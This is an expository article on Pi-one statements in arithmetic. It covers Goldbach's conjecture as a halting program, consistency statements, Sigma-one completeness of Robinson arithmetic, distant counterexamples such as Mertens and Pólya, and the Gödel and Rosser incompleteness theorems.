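# Pi-one statements: refutable by one counterexample, possibly true without a proof

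## What is a Pi-one statement?

In mathematical logic, a Pi-one statement (usually written $\Pi^0_1$) is a claim that every whole number passes some test that a computer can run on any given number and always finish. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" and "this program never halts" are both Pi-one statements. If a Pi-one statement is false, some number fails the test, and anyone who has that number can confirm the failure by running the test. If the statement is true, testing numbers one by one can't establish that, because there is always another number to test, so certainty requires a proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no reasonable list of axioms is enough to prove every true Pi-one statement. This matters to people who ask for proofs that an AI system is safe, because the claim that a piece of software never does some forbidden thing can be a Pi-one statement.

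### Tests that always finish

A test is computable if one fixed program takes any whole number n, runs for a finite time and answers yes or no. "Is n prime?" is computable because a program can divide n by every number from 2 up to n − 1 and check whether any division leaves no remainder. This method is impractical for large numbers, such as those with forty digits, but the definition sets no limit on running time.

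By contrast, the obvious program for "does n appear somewhere in the decimal digits of the square root of 2?" computes one digit after another and stops when it finds n. If n is not there, the program runs forever and never outputs no. A search of only the first million digits always ends, so the question with that limit is computable. Most of what follows depends on this difference between a search with a limit and a search without one.

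A **Pi-one statement** has the form "for every number n, P(n)", where P is a computable test. A **Sigma-one statement** has the form "there is a number n with P(n)", where P is again computable. The negation of a Pi-one statement is a Sigma-one statement, because if not every number passes the test, then some number, called a counterexample, fails it.

Textbooks often state the definition in terms of formulas. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the part after "for every x" may contain only bounded quantifiers, such as "for every y below x" instead of "for every y", so a computer can check all the cases for any given x. The two definitions pick out the same statements, because a single number can encode the complete record of a computation, and checking that record step by step needs only bounded searches. Coding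 also allows several variables. The number $2^n 3^m$ can stand for the pair (n, m), so "for every n and every m, P(n, m)" is still Pi-one.

### Goldbach's conjecture as a program

In 1742 Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler proposing that every whole number above 2 is the sum of three primes. According to ThatsMaths' *Goldbach’s Conjecture*, Euler replied that this would follow from a simpler claim, now called Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For instance, 8 = 5 + 3, 16 = 13 + 3 and 36 = 29 + 7. The conjecture was still open in September 2026, when 新智元 reported an AI proof of a weaker version in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*.

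For any one even number the test is finite, since both primes have to be smaller than the number itself. A few lines of Python therefore suffice to search for a counterexample:

```
def is_prime(k):
    return k > 1 and all(k % d != 0 for d in range(2, k))

n = 4
while any(is_prime(p) and is_prime(n - p) for p in range(2, n)):
    n = n + 2
print(n)
```

The program starts with n = 4 and tries every way of splitting n into p and n − p. If some split gives two primes, it moves on to the next even number. If no split does, it prints n and halts. (A real computer would eventually run out of memory, so logicians assume a machine that can always get more.) The program therefore never halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. If it does halt, the number it prints is the smallest counterexample.

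The same construction works for any computable test P, not just tests involving primes. A program that runs P on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts at the first failure, runs forever exactly when "for every n, P(n)" is true. Every Pi-one statement is therefore equivalent to a claim that some program never halts. Conversely, every such claim is Pi-one, because "program M never halts" is equivalent to "for every t, M is still running after t steps", and running M for t steps is a test that always finishes.

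Logicians have carried out the translation in detail for Turing machines, the simplest standard model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of instructions, and the number of "states" in the table measures the program's size. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a 4,888-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample. The smallest such machine that Blanchard and colleagues list has 25 states, and its builders verified the construction in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs.

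Paul Erdős conjectured in 1979 that for every n above 8, $2^n$ has at least one digit 2 when written in base 3. The problem is still open. The only known powers of 2 without a digit 2 are 1, 4 and 256, which in base 3 are 1, 11 and 100111. *On the hardness of knowing busy beaver values BB(15) and BB(5, 4)* (Stérin and Woods, 2021) describes a 15-state machine that halts if and only if the conjecture is false. The machine repeatedly doubles a number written in base 3 and scans each result for a 2. When it finds none, it adds one to a counter, and it halts once the counter has gone past the three known cases.

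### Theories, proofs and Con(T)

A theory is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving new statements from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Because of the requirement, checking whether a list proves a given statement is a computable test. The program that runs this test is called a proof checker, and it always finishes.

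Three theories come up again and again:

- **Robinson arithmetic (Q)** has seven axioms about zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. It has no principle of induction, which makes it very weak.
- **Peano arithmetic (PA)** is Q plus induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each property that the language of arithmetic can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but recognising them is routine.
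- **ZFC** is the standard list of axioms for set theory, and it is more than strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. Its subject is sets, but sets can stand in for the whole numbers, so ZFC proves theorems of arithmetic too.

A theory is inconsistent if it proves some statement and also that statement's negation. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including 0 = 1, so to ask whether a theory T is consistent is to ask whether T has a proof of 0 = 1. Proofs are finite strings of symbols. Give each symbol a number and combine the numbers of a string into one, as Gödel did, and every proof gets a code number from which a computer can recover it. Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, then becomes:

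*For every number n, n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T.*

We can test a given n by decoding it, running the proof checker on the result, and seeing whether the last line is 0 = 1. Each of these steps finishes, so Con(T) is Pi-one. The matching program goes through the code numbers in order and halts if it finds a proof of a contradiction. Con(ZFC) is no more complicated in this respect than Con(Q), because it concerns only finite strings of symbols, even though the axioms of ZFC concern very large infinite sets. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove Con(ZFC).

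### The Riemann hypothesis, restated for whole numbers

The Riemann hypothesis does not look like a Pi-one statement, because it concerns the complex numbers, and no program can go through them one at a time, since no list contains them all. It says that every nonreal zero of the zeta function has real part exactly 1/2. For a complex number s with real part above 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$, and it extends to every complex number except 1. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

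Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about whole numbers alone. Write $\sigma(n)$ for the sum of the divisors of n, and $H_n$ for $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$. The claim is that for every n from 1 upwards,

$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n} \log H_n,$$

where log is the natural logarithm. The divisors of 10 are 1, 2, 5 and 10, which add up to 18, as *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) works out; the right-hand side is about 23.03. For 12, which has more divisors for its size, the inequality only just holds: 28 against about 28.32.

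The equivalence rests on earlier work by Guy Robin, and both halves compare $\sigma(n)$ with the quantity $e^{\gamma} n \log\log n$, where $\gamma$ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Robin proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, $\sigma(n)$ never exceeds that quantity for n above 5040. Lagarias proved that the right-hand side of the inequality is always larger than that quantity, so the inequality holds for these n, and a computer check confirmed it for the numbers up to 5040. Robin also showed that if the hypothesis is false, $\sigma(n)$ exceeds the quantity infinitely often, by at least a constant times $n \log\log n / (\log n)^{\beta}$ for some $\beta$ below 1/2. The right-hand side of the inequality exceeds the quantity by at most $7n/\log n$, which is less for large n, so the inequality would fail for infinitely many n. A search for a counterexample could have skipped most numbers,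 because MacArevey (2026) proved in *On the Lagarias Inequality and Superabundant Numbers* that the smallest one would have to be "superabundant", meaning that $\sigma(n)/n$ is larger for it than for any smaller number.

The inequality is not yet properly Pi-one, because its right-hand side is usually not a whole number or a fraction, and a computer can only approximate it. If the two sides were exactly equal for some n, a program that kept adding digits to see which was larger would never stop. Putting the precision into the statement fixes this: for every n and every k, calculating the right-hand side to k digits, with a guaranteed margin of error, does not show $\sigma(n)$ to be larger. Each pair (n, k) takes a finite calculation, and any real violation would show up at some k. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 744-state Turing machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is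 false, so given the proof, that machine runs forever.

### Statements that no single instance refutes

The twin prime conjecture is the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, like 11 and 13. Equivalently, for every n there is a p larger than n such that p and p + 2 are both prime. A counterexample would be an n with no twin primes beyond it. A computer can't confirm one by searching alone, because the search for p has no upper limit and the next pair may always be further out.

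Statements of the form "for every n there is an m with P(n, m)", with P computable, are **Pi-two**. To refute one, one has to name an n and establish the Pi-one statement that no m works for it. "This program halts on every input" is Pi-two because it means that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped. An input on which the program runs forever would refute the claim, but watching the program run on that input would never show that it runs forever.

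Some Pi-two statements can be proved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 model had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (新智元, 2026) compares this result with the bound of 70 million that Yitang Zhang proved in 2013. Both theorems have the same Pi-two form as the twin prime conjecture.

Part of the Collatz conjecture is a Pi-one statement. The conjecture concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it, adds 1 and halves the result if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeating the rule gives 3, 5, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. A starting number could fail by entering a loop that avoids 1. A finite computation would reveal such a loop, so the claim that none exists is Pi-one. But a starting number could also fail by growing without end, and Stérin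 and Woods point out that nobody knows how a program could detect this, so there is no obvious way to write a program that halts if and only if the Collatz conjecture is false.

These labels describe a statement as people currently know how to write it. The Riemann hypothesis did not look Pi-one in Riemann's version, and someone may yet find a Pi-one equivalent of the twin prime conjecture. Limiting the inner search also changes the form. "For every n above 2, a pair of twin primes lies between n and $2^n$" is Pi-one because the range is finite for each n. This claim is stronger than the twin prime conjecture, so it could be false even if the conjecture is true.

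| Statement | Form | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Goldbach's conjecture | Pi-one | One even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes |
| Con(T) | Pi-one | One proof of 0 = 1 in T |
| Riemann hypothesis, in Lagarias's form | Pi-one | One n that violates the inequality (none exists, since the hypothesis is proved) |
| "Program M never halts" | Pi-one | One run of M that ends |
| "Program M halts" | Sigma-one | A proof that M runs forever |
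| Twin prime conjecture | Pi-two | A number n, with a proof that no twin primes lie beyond it |
| "Program M halts on every input" | Pi-two | An input, with a proof that M runs forever on it |

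## Why is every false Pi-one statement refutable?

A counterexample is enough to show that a Pi-one statement is false, but a formal refutation requires a proof of its negation from the axioms of a theory. Robinson arithmetic (Q) is weak, but it and every theory containing it prove every true Sigma-one statement. This property is called **Sigma-one completeness**. The negation of a false Pi-one statement is a true Sigma-one statement, so Q refutes every false Pi-one statement.

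Q can refute every false Pi-one statement, even though it proves little else, because a refutation needs only particular cases. The course notes *Robinson's Arithmetic* point out that Q cannot prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y. But it does prove every particular case, such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2.

### What Q proves about particular numbers

The language of Q has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", and the signs + and ×. The number 3 is SSS0. The seven axioms hold for all x and y:

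1. If Sx = Sy, then x = y.
2. Sx is never 0.
3. If x is not 0, then x = Sz for some z.
4. Adding 0 changes nothing: x + 0 = x.
5. Adding the next number after y gives the next number after x + y: x + Sy = S(x + y).
6. Multiplying by 0 gives 0: x × 0 = 0.
7. Multiplying by the next number after y adds one more x: x × Sy = (x × y) + x.

"x < y" is short for "there is a z with Sz + x = y". The proof below follows the Open Logic Project's *Σ1 completeness*, which builds up from simple statements to complicated ones.

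Axioms 4 and 5 are enough to compute any sum. For 2 + 2 they give SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0, which is 4. Axioms 6 and 7 turn multiplication into repeated addition. Together, the four axioms reduce any expression without variables, such as (2 + 3) × 4, to a row of S's followed by 0. Two expressions with the same value reduce to the same row, so Q proves them equal.

If the values differ, Q proves that too. For example, if 2 = 4, that is, SS0 = SSSS0, then using axiom 1 twice to remove an S from each side gives 0 = SS0, which contradicts axiom 2. Comparisons work similarly. Q proves 2 < 5 because S2 + 2 = 5. It refutes 5 < 2 because Sz + 5 = 2 would reduce to SSSSz = 0, which again contradicts axiom 2.

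The next case is bounded quantifiers, as in "every x below 3 has property φ". Q has to prove that the only numbers below 3 are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose x < 3, so that Sz + x = 3 for some z. By axiom 3, either x is 0 or x = Sy for some y. If x = Sy, axioms 5 and 1 give Sz + y = 2, so y < 2. The same argument applied to y lowers the bound to 1, and then to 0, and axioms 2 to 5 rule out any number below 0. Q has no induction and so cannot treat all bounds at once, but it can prove the result for each particular bound k in k rounds of this argument.

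Given the list of cases, Q proves that "every x below k has property φ" is equivalent to "φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(k − 1)", and that "some x below k has property φ" is equivalent to the same list joined by "or". Q can prove an "and" statement by proving each part, and an "or" statement by proving one part. The same expansion works for nested quantifiers, so Q proves every true statement whose quantifiers are all bounded.

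Suppose "there is an n with P(n)" is true, where P has only bounded quantifiers. Then some number, say 40, has property P. Q proves P(40), and "there is an n with P(n)" follows in one logical step. If P is given as a program rather than a formula, the witness also encodes the record of the program's run on n, and Q proves that each line of the record is correct.

Checking instances one by one cannot prove a true Pi-one statement. Q proves P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on separately, but a proof is a finite list and cannot contain infinitely many of these proofs.

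### A refutation worked through

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47 and 53. At n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41, so the Pi-one statement "n² + n + 41 is prime for every n" is false.

To refute it in Q, we first write "m is prime" with bounded quantifiers, as "m is greater than 1, and no a and b below m satisfy a × b = m."

1. 40 × 40 + 40 + 41 = 1681.
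2. 41 × 41 = 1681.
3. 41 < 1681, because S1639 + 41 = 1681.
4. So there are a and b below 1681 with a × b = 1681, namely 41 and 41, and 40 × 40 + 40 + 41 is not prime.
5. So there is an n for which n × n + n + 41 is not prime.

Lines 4 and 5 use only logic. Lines 1 and 2 are calculations, and each takes 1,764 applications of axioms 4 to 7 if we work it out one S at a time. A proof checker can easily do these calculations, which would be tedious by hand.

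This refutation is short because a pair of factors is enough to show that a number is not prime. Proving in Q that a number is prime takes much longer by the general method. For n = 39 the formula gives 1601, and the proof would have to check that a × b differs from 1601 for all 2,563,201 pairs of numbers below 1601. Refuting Goldbach's conjecture with a counterexample would also take a long proof, because it would have to go through every way of splitting the even number in two and show each time that at least one part is not prime.

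### The formalised version

The proof of Sigma-one completeness is itself an argument about whole numbers and finite strings of symbols, and PA is strong enough to carry it out. For each Sigma-one statement σ, PA proves:

*If σ is true, then there is a proof of σ in PA.*

Here "there is a proof of σ in PA" is a statement about code numbers, like the ones in Con(T). PA proves by induction on n that, for all m and n, there is a formal proof of the value of m + n. When n is 0, the proof uses axiom 4. Given a proof for n, one more use of axiom 5 gives a proof for n + 1. PA proves the corresponding facts for multiplication in the same way, and for bounded quantifiers by induction on the bound. Finally, if some n has property P, a proof of P(n) exists, and adding one line turns it into a proof of "there is an n with P(n)".

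PA proves this conditional even if σ is false or nobody knows whether it is true. For example, let σ be "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes", which is the negation of Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody has settled the conjecture, but PA proves that if it is false, then PA refutes it. Equivalently, PA proves that if PA does not refute the conjecture, then it is true.

"PA proves X" is also Sigma-one, since it means that a number with a checkable property exists. So PA proves "if PA proves X, then PA proves that PA proves X". The usual proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA cannot prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent, relies on this step.

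### Two conjectures with distant counterexamples

Sigma-one completeness guarantees a refutation of every false Pi-one statement, but it gives no information about how large the first counterexample is. Two conjectures from number theory seemed true for a long time because their counterexamples are so large.

The score of a whole number is +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So 6 = 2 × 3 has score +1, 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has score −1, and 1, which has no prime factors, has score +1. Let L(x) be the total score of the numbers from 1 to x. *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function* (Tanaka, 1980) lists the first ten values of L(x) as 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2, −1 and 0. Pólya's conjecture (1919) is that L(x) is never positive when x is 2 or more.

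The numerical evidence at the time went up to x = 1500, according to Humphries (2011), in *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture*. Albert Ingham soon showed that the conjecture would force a suspicious pattern on the zeros of the zeta function, so C. Brian Haselgrove's disproof in 1958 was no great surprise. Haselgrove estimated that a counterexample lay near $1.8 \times 10^{361}$, but R. Sherman Lehman found a much smaller one, 906,180,359, in 1960. In 1980 Tanaka found the smallest, 906,150,257, where L(x) is +1.

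*A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function* describes a scan of every number up to 250 billion, made around 1994. The scan found no counterexamples beyond Tanaka's. In 2008, Borwein, Ferguson and Mossinghoff found a much larger violation at x = 351,753,358,289,465, where L(x) is 1,160,327.

In the Mertens conjecture, a number scores 0 if it is divisible by a square above 1, and otherwise +1 or −1 as before. Let M(x) be the total of the scores up to x. Franz Mertens worked out M(x) by hand up to 10,000 and in 1897 conjectured that |M(x)| is less than √x for every x above 1. For whole numbers, this means that M(x)² is less than x, which a computer can check for each x, so the conjecture is Pi-one. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985, but nobody has yet found an x that violates it.

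Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, explain how such a disproof is possible. Assume that the conjecture is true. Then M(x)/√x is close to a sum of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function above the real axis:

$$2\sum \alpha \cos(\gamma y - \psi), \qquad y = \log x.$$

Here γ is the height of the zero, and α and ψ are constants that set the size and starting point of its wave. The sizes α add up to infinity, so the total would go above 1 if enough of the large waves peaked at nearly the same y. Odlyzko and te Riele found such a y using LLL, an algorithm for finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). They concluded that M(x)/√x goes above 1.06 infinitely often. Their proof does not give any x where this happens.

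In 1987, János Pintz showed how to turn a suitable y into an upper limit on the smallest counterexample. With the 1985 data, the limit was $e^{3.21 \times 10^{64}}$. Better searches reduced the exponent to $1.59 \times 10^{40}$ in 2006 and about $10^{29}$ in 2023. Kim and Nguyen reached $e^{1.96 \times 10^{19}}$, a number with about $8.5 \times 10^{18}$ digits, using about half a day of computing on a single core. Kotnik and van de Lune had used the growth of M(x) in their experiments to estimate the smallest counterexample at $e^{5.15 \times 10^{23}}$, well above this limit. The computed values were a poor guide both to whether the conjecture fails and to where it first fails.

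Hurst (2026), in *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function*, computed M(x) for every x up to $10^{16}$ and found no counterexample to the Mertens conjecture. The computation took 7.4 days, compared with 7.5 months in 2018. Hurst also computed single values for larger x, including M($10^{25}$) = −258,560,632,948, which is about 8% of the way to the conjectured limit.

The smallest counterexample to the Mertens conjecture lies between $10^{16}$ and $e^{1.96 \times 10^{19}}$. Q refutes the conjecture by Sigma-one completeness. But a refutation built as in the 1681 example would have to contain the counterexample written as a row of more than $10^{16}$ S's, even before any arithmetic. The known refutation is far shorter because it uses complex analysis instead of writing the number down.

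Both conjectures imply the Riemann hypothesis, which was part of their appeal. The hypothesis implies neither of them, so their failure was not evidence against it. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the Lean proof of the hypothesis runs to 17 million lines.

### No computable bound on the least counterexample

A rule for when to stop looking for a counterexample would help. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every false Pi-one statement with L symbols has a counterexample no larger than f(L). Then we could settle Goldbach's conjecture by counting its symbols, computing f(L) and testing every even number up to f(L).

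No such function exists, because it would solve the halting problem, the task of deciding for any given program whether it ever halts. Given a program M, we would proceed like this:

1. Write out the Pi-one statement "for every t, M is still running after t steps" and count its symbols, L.
2. Compute f(L).
3. Run M for f(L) steps.

If M halts within that time, we have our answer. If it doesn't, the statement has no counterexample up to f(L), so by the assumption about f it has none at all, and M runs forever.

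Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a program p halts when given an input x. Write a new program D that takes any program p, uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite: it loops forever if H answers yes and halts if H answers no. Now give D its own text. It halts exactly if it does not halt, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. (Programs that take no input are no easier, since we can write the input into the program.)

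Making f grow faster does not help. Suppose f(L) is a tower of L twos, $2^{2^{2^{\cdot^{\cdot}}}}$, so that f(4) is 65,536 and f(5) has 19,729 digits. Infinitely many false Pi-one statements still have a least counterexample larger than f of their length. If only finitely many did, we could raise f at those lengths and get a computable bound after all. The busy beaver numbers, the longest finite running times of Turing machines of each size, grow faster than every computable function for the same reason.

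Mathematicians can still find a bound for a particular statement, as Pintz did for the Mertens conjecture, but no single method can work for all such statements.

Searching for a formal refutation instead of a counterexample runs into the same obstacle. The Open Logic Project uses the halting problem to show that no program can decide which statements Q proves. If some computable function of a statement's length bounded the length of its shortest proof in Q, a program could decide this by checking every string up to that bound. Pudlak (1998) likewise states in *The Lengths of Proofs* that no computable function bounds the size of a formula's proof in first-order logic, the system of rules that Q, PA and ZFC all use. A false Pi-one statement can therefore fit on one line even though its shortest refutation in Q is too long for anyone to write down.

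## How can a Pi-one statement be true but unprovable?

Every false Pi-one statement can be refuted in Q, but a true one need not have a proof. By the modern form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent theory T that contains Q, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true Pi-one statement unproved. The theorem needs the checking requirement because without it we could take every true statement as an axiom. The shortest proof of the theorem uses the halting problem. Gödel's own proof takes more work, but it also leads to the second incompleteness theorem, which concerns Con(T).

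### A proof from the halting problem

Let T be a consistent theory containing Q, and suppose that T proves every true statement of the form "program M never halts". Then we could find out whether any given program M halts by alternating between two tasks:

1. Run M for one more step. If it halts, answer "halts".
2. Check one more string of symbols to see whether it is a proof in T of "M never halts". If it is, answer "never halts".

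This procedure always gives an answer. If M halts, running it long enough will show this, and if M never halts, T has a proof of that by assumption, so the search will eventually find it.

The answer is also always right. The only possible mistake would be to answer "never halts" about a program M that does halt. But Q proves "M halts" for every program M that halts, by Sigma-one completeness, so T would prove both "M halts" and "M never halts". This is impossible because T is consistent.

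So the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Therefore some program runs forever, but T cannot prove that it does. *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* (Michel, 2004) gives this argument for Turing machines and for theories such as PA and ZFC.

Stephen Kleene gave a version of the argument that also identifies the program. Let K be the program that takes a number n, searches T for a proof of "program number n never halts on input n", and halts if it finds one. Let k be K's own number. On input k, K halts exactly if T proves that it never halts. If it did halt, Q would prove that it halts, and T would be inconsistent. So K runs forever on input k, and T cannot prove this.

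If T is sound, it cannot refute the true statement "K never halts on input k", because the statement's negation would then be a false theorem. But a consistent theory can still have false theorems. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that every consistent theory containing Q has a consistent extension that wrongly proves that its own version of K halts. Kleene's argument therefore gives a true statement that T does not prove, but consistency alone does not guarantee that the statement is independent of T.

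### The Gödel sentence

In 1931 Gödel built a Pi-one statement G that is true exactly if it has no proof in T. Under the usual codings, G can't contain its own code number, because that number, written as a row of S's, would be longer than G. Gödel used substitution instead.

Take a formula with a variable, such as "x is even", and suppose that its code number is 100. (Real code numbers are much larger.) Putting the formula's own code number in place of x gives the statement "100 is even". We can call this operation self-substitution. It is computable, since a program can decode 100, make the replacement and work out the code number of the result. Now we can build G:

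1. Let A(x) be the formula "no number is the code of a proof in T of the statement that self-substitution produces from formula number x".
2. A(x) is itself a formula, so it has a code number, a.
3. Let G be the statement A(a).

G is about the statement that self-substitution produces from formula number a. That formula is A(x), and self-substitution turns it into A(a), which is G. So G is true if and only if T has no proof of G, and Q can prove this equivalence because it reduces to a calculation. G is Pi-one because it amounts to "for every n, n is not the code of a proof of G in T". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudolf Carnap was apparently the first to see, in 1934, that the same construction works for any property the language can express, a result now called the diagonal lemma.

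Suppose that T proves G, and let n be the code of a proof. Checking the proof is a finite computation, so Q proves "n is the code of a proof of G". T therefore proves that G has a proof, and by the equivalence it also proves the negation of G, so T is inconsistent. Hence if T is consistent, it does not prove G. In that case no number is the code of a proof of G, so G is true.

Showing that T does not refute G takes a stronger assumption than consistency. Suppose that T is consistent but proves the negation of G, which amounts to the false statement "some n is the code of a proof of G". T also proves, for each particular number, that it is not the code of such a proof. These theorems cannot all be true, but deriving a contradiction from them would take infinitely many of them, and a proof can use only finitely many.

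Gödel excluded this case by assuming that T is **omega-consistent**, which means that T never proves "some n has P" for a property P while also proving, for each particular number, that it does not have P. If T is omega-consistent, it cannot refute G, so G is independent of T. A weaker assumption is enough, namely that T proves no false Sigma-one statements. For theories containing PA, Assadi and Salehi (2020), in *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences*, give the exact condition, which is that T does not prove its own inconsistency.

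### Rosser's improvement

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough if we use a different sentence. Rosser's sentence R is equivalent to the following:

*For every n, if n is the code of a proof of R in T, then some number below n is the code of a proof of not-R in T.*

The diagonal lemma provides such a sentence. R is Pi-one because the search for a proof of not-R stops at n.

Suppose that T is consistent and proves R, and let n be the code of the proof. No number below n is the code of a proof of not-R, and Q proves this by a separate calculation for each number. So Q proves that n is a counterexample to R. T therefore proves not-R as well as R, which contradicts the assumption that T is consistent.

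Suppose now that T is consistent and proves not-R, and let m be the code of that proof. Q proves that no number up to m is the code of a proof of R. Any proof of R must therefore have a code above m, so m is a smaller code of a proof of not-R. This is what R requires, so Q proves R, and T is again inconsistent.

A consistent T therefore neither proves nor refutes R. R is true if every proof of R in T meets a certain condition, and this holds because there are no such proofs.

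*Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, by Scott Aaronson, gives a version of this argument that uses programs. It considers a task easier than the halting problem. Given a program M, a solver must accept if M accepts and reject if M rejects. If M runs forever, the solver may give either answer, but it must still halt. No program can do this, for the same reason as before. If a solver existed, a program could run the solver on its own code and then return the opposite answer, which would make the solver wrong.

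If a consistent theory containing Q could prove or disprove every statement, we could use it to solve this task. We would search for a proof or a disproof of "M accepts", and accept or reject accordingly. If M accepts or rejects, Q proves the correct answer, and a consistent theory cannot also prove the wrong one. Since the task is impossible, no such theory exists. After publishing the argument, Aaronson learned that Kleene's 1967 textbook contains essentially the same one.

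### The second incompleteness theorem

Gödel announced the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. John von Neumann was in the audience, and that November he wrote to Gödel that, as a consequence, T cannot prove Con(T) if T is consistent. Gödel had also found this result. The standard proof requires T to be somewhat stronger than Q, and PA is strong enough.

The proof that a consistent T does not prove G is itself an argument about finite strings of symbols, so T can carry it out. Inside T, it runs as follows:

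1. Suppose that G has a proof in T.
2. Then T proves that G has a proof in T. (This is the formalised version of Sigma-one completeness.)
3. By the equivalence, T proves not-G.
4. T therefore proves both G and not-G, so T is inconsistent.
5. So if T is consistent, G has no proof in T, and G is true.

T thus proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G. But a consistent T does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(T) either. T also proves the converse, "if G, then Con(T)", because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including G. G and Con(T) are therefore equivalent in T.

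Kleene's program K gives another proof that a consistent T cannot prove Con(T), similar to the one in *godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines*. T can prove that if T is consistent, K never halts on input k. So if T proved Con(T), it would also prove that K never halts on input k. K would then find that proof and halt, and T would be inconsistent.

The theorem depends on how we write "T is consistent". The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that T can prove a version based on Rosser's idea: "no proof of 0 = 1 has a smaller code than every proof of 0 ≠ 1". If T is consistent, we can easily prove this in T by taking any proof of 0 ≠ 1 and checking that none of the finitely many numbers up to its code is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. A proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code would not make the claim false, so proving the claim gives no assurance that T is consistent.

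The results so far need the following assumptions about a theory T that contains Q:

| Result | Assumption about T |
|---|---|
| T does not prove G, and G is true | T is consistent |
| T does not refute G | Omega-consistency is enough; if T contains PA, the exact condition is that T does not prove its own inconsistency |
| T neither proves nor refutes R, and R is true | T is consistent |
| T does not prove Con(T) | T is consistent and contains enough induction (PA suffices) |

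### A program that searches ZFC for a contradiction

The following program looks for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC:

```
n = 0
while not proves_0_equals_1(n):
    n = n + 1
print(n)
```

The function `proves_0_equals_1` is the test in the definition of Con(ZFC), so the program halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent.

Suppose ZFC is consistent. Then the program runs forever. ZFC proves that the program is still running after any particular number of steps, such as a million, because checking this takes only a finite calculation. But ZFC does not prove that the program never halts, because that would amount to proving Con(ZFC).

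We can add "this program halts" to ZFC as an axiom without creating a contradiction, because a contradiction would mean that ZFC proves the program never halts. The enlarged theory proves the false statement that the program halts. It also proves, for each particular t, that the program is still running after t steps, so it is consistent but not omega-consistent. Because it proves its own inconsistency, it refutes its own Gödel sentence, which is why Gödel's proof of independence requires more than consistency.

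### Two misreadings

"Unprovable" always means unprovable in a particular theory. People sometimes leave this out when they summarise the first incompleteness theorem as "some truths cannot be proved". Any statement is provable in a theory that has it as an axiom, and there is often a proof that doesn't simply assume the statement. For example, PA cannot prove Con(PA), but ZFC can. Gerhard Gentzen also proved Con(PA) in 1936, using a form of induction that goes beyond PA's.

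The same applies to software that checks proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that two of the checkers they ran on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. That guarantee is "relative to set theory". The second theorem implies that a consistent system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove that a checker for all its own proofs will never accept a proof of 0 = 1, so such a guarantee needs axioms from outside the system.

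Adding axioms does not remove incompleteness, though. If we add G to T, the new theory has its own Gödel sentence, and the theorem applies again as long as the theory is consistent and a computer can check its proofs. Some theories that do not contain Q are complete. For example, Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication settles every statement in its language.

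The other misreading is that the theorem gives a reason to think that some famous open problem is unprovable. The proofs produce particular statements, such as G, R and Con(T), and G and R would be enormously long and of no independent interest if written out in full. They give no information about Goldbach's conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis was open for more than 160 years and turned out to have a proof. To show that a familiar statement is unprovable in a given theory, someone has to prove that separately. For example, Reuben Goodstein proved a theorem in 1944 about certain sequences of whole numbers that always end at 0. Only in 1982 did Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris show that PA cannot prove it. (Goodstein's theorem is Pi-two, because there is no simple limit on how long a sequence takes to end.)

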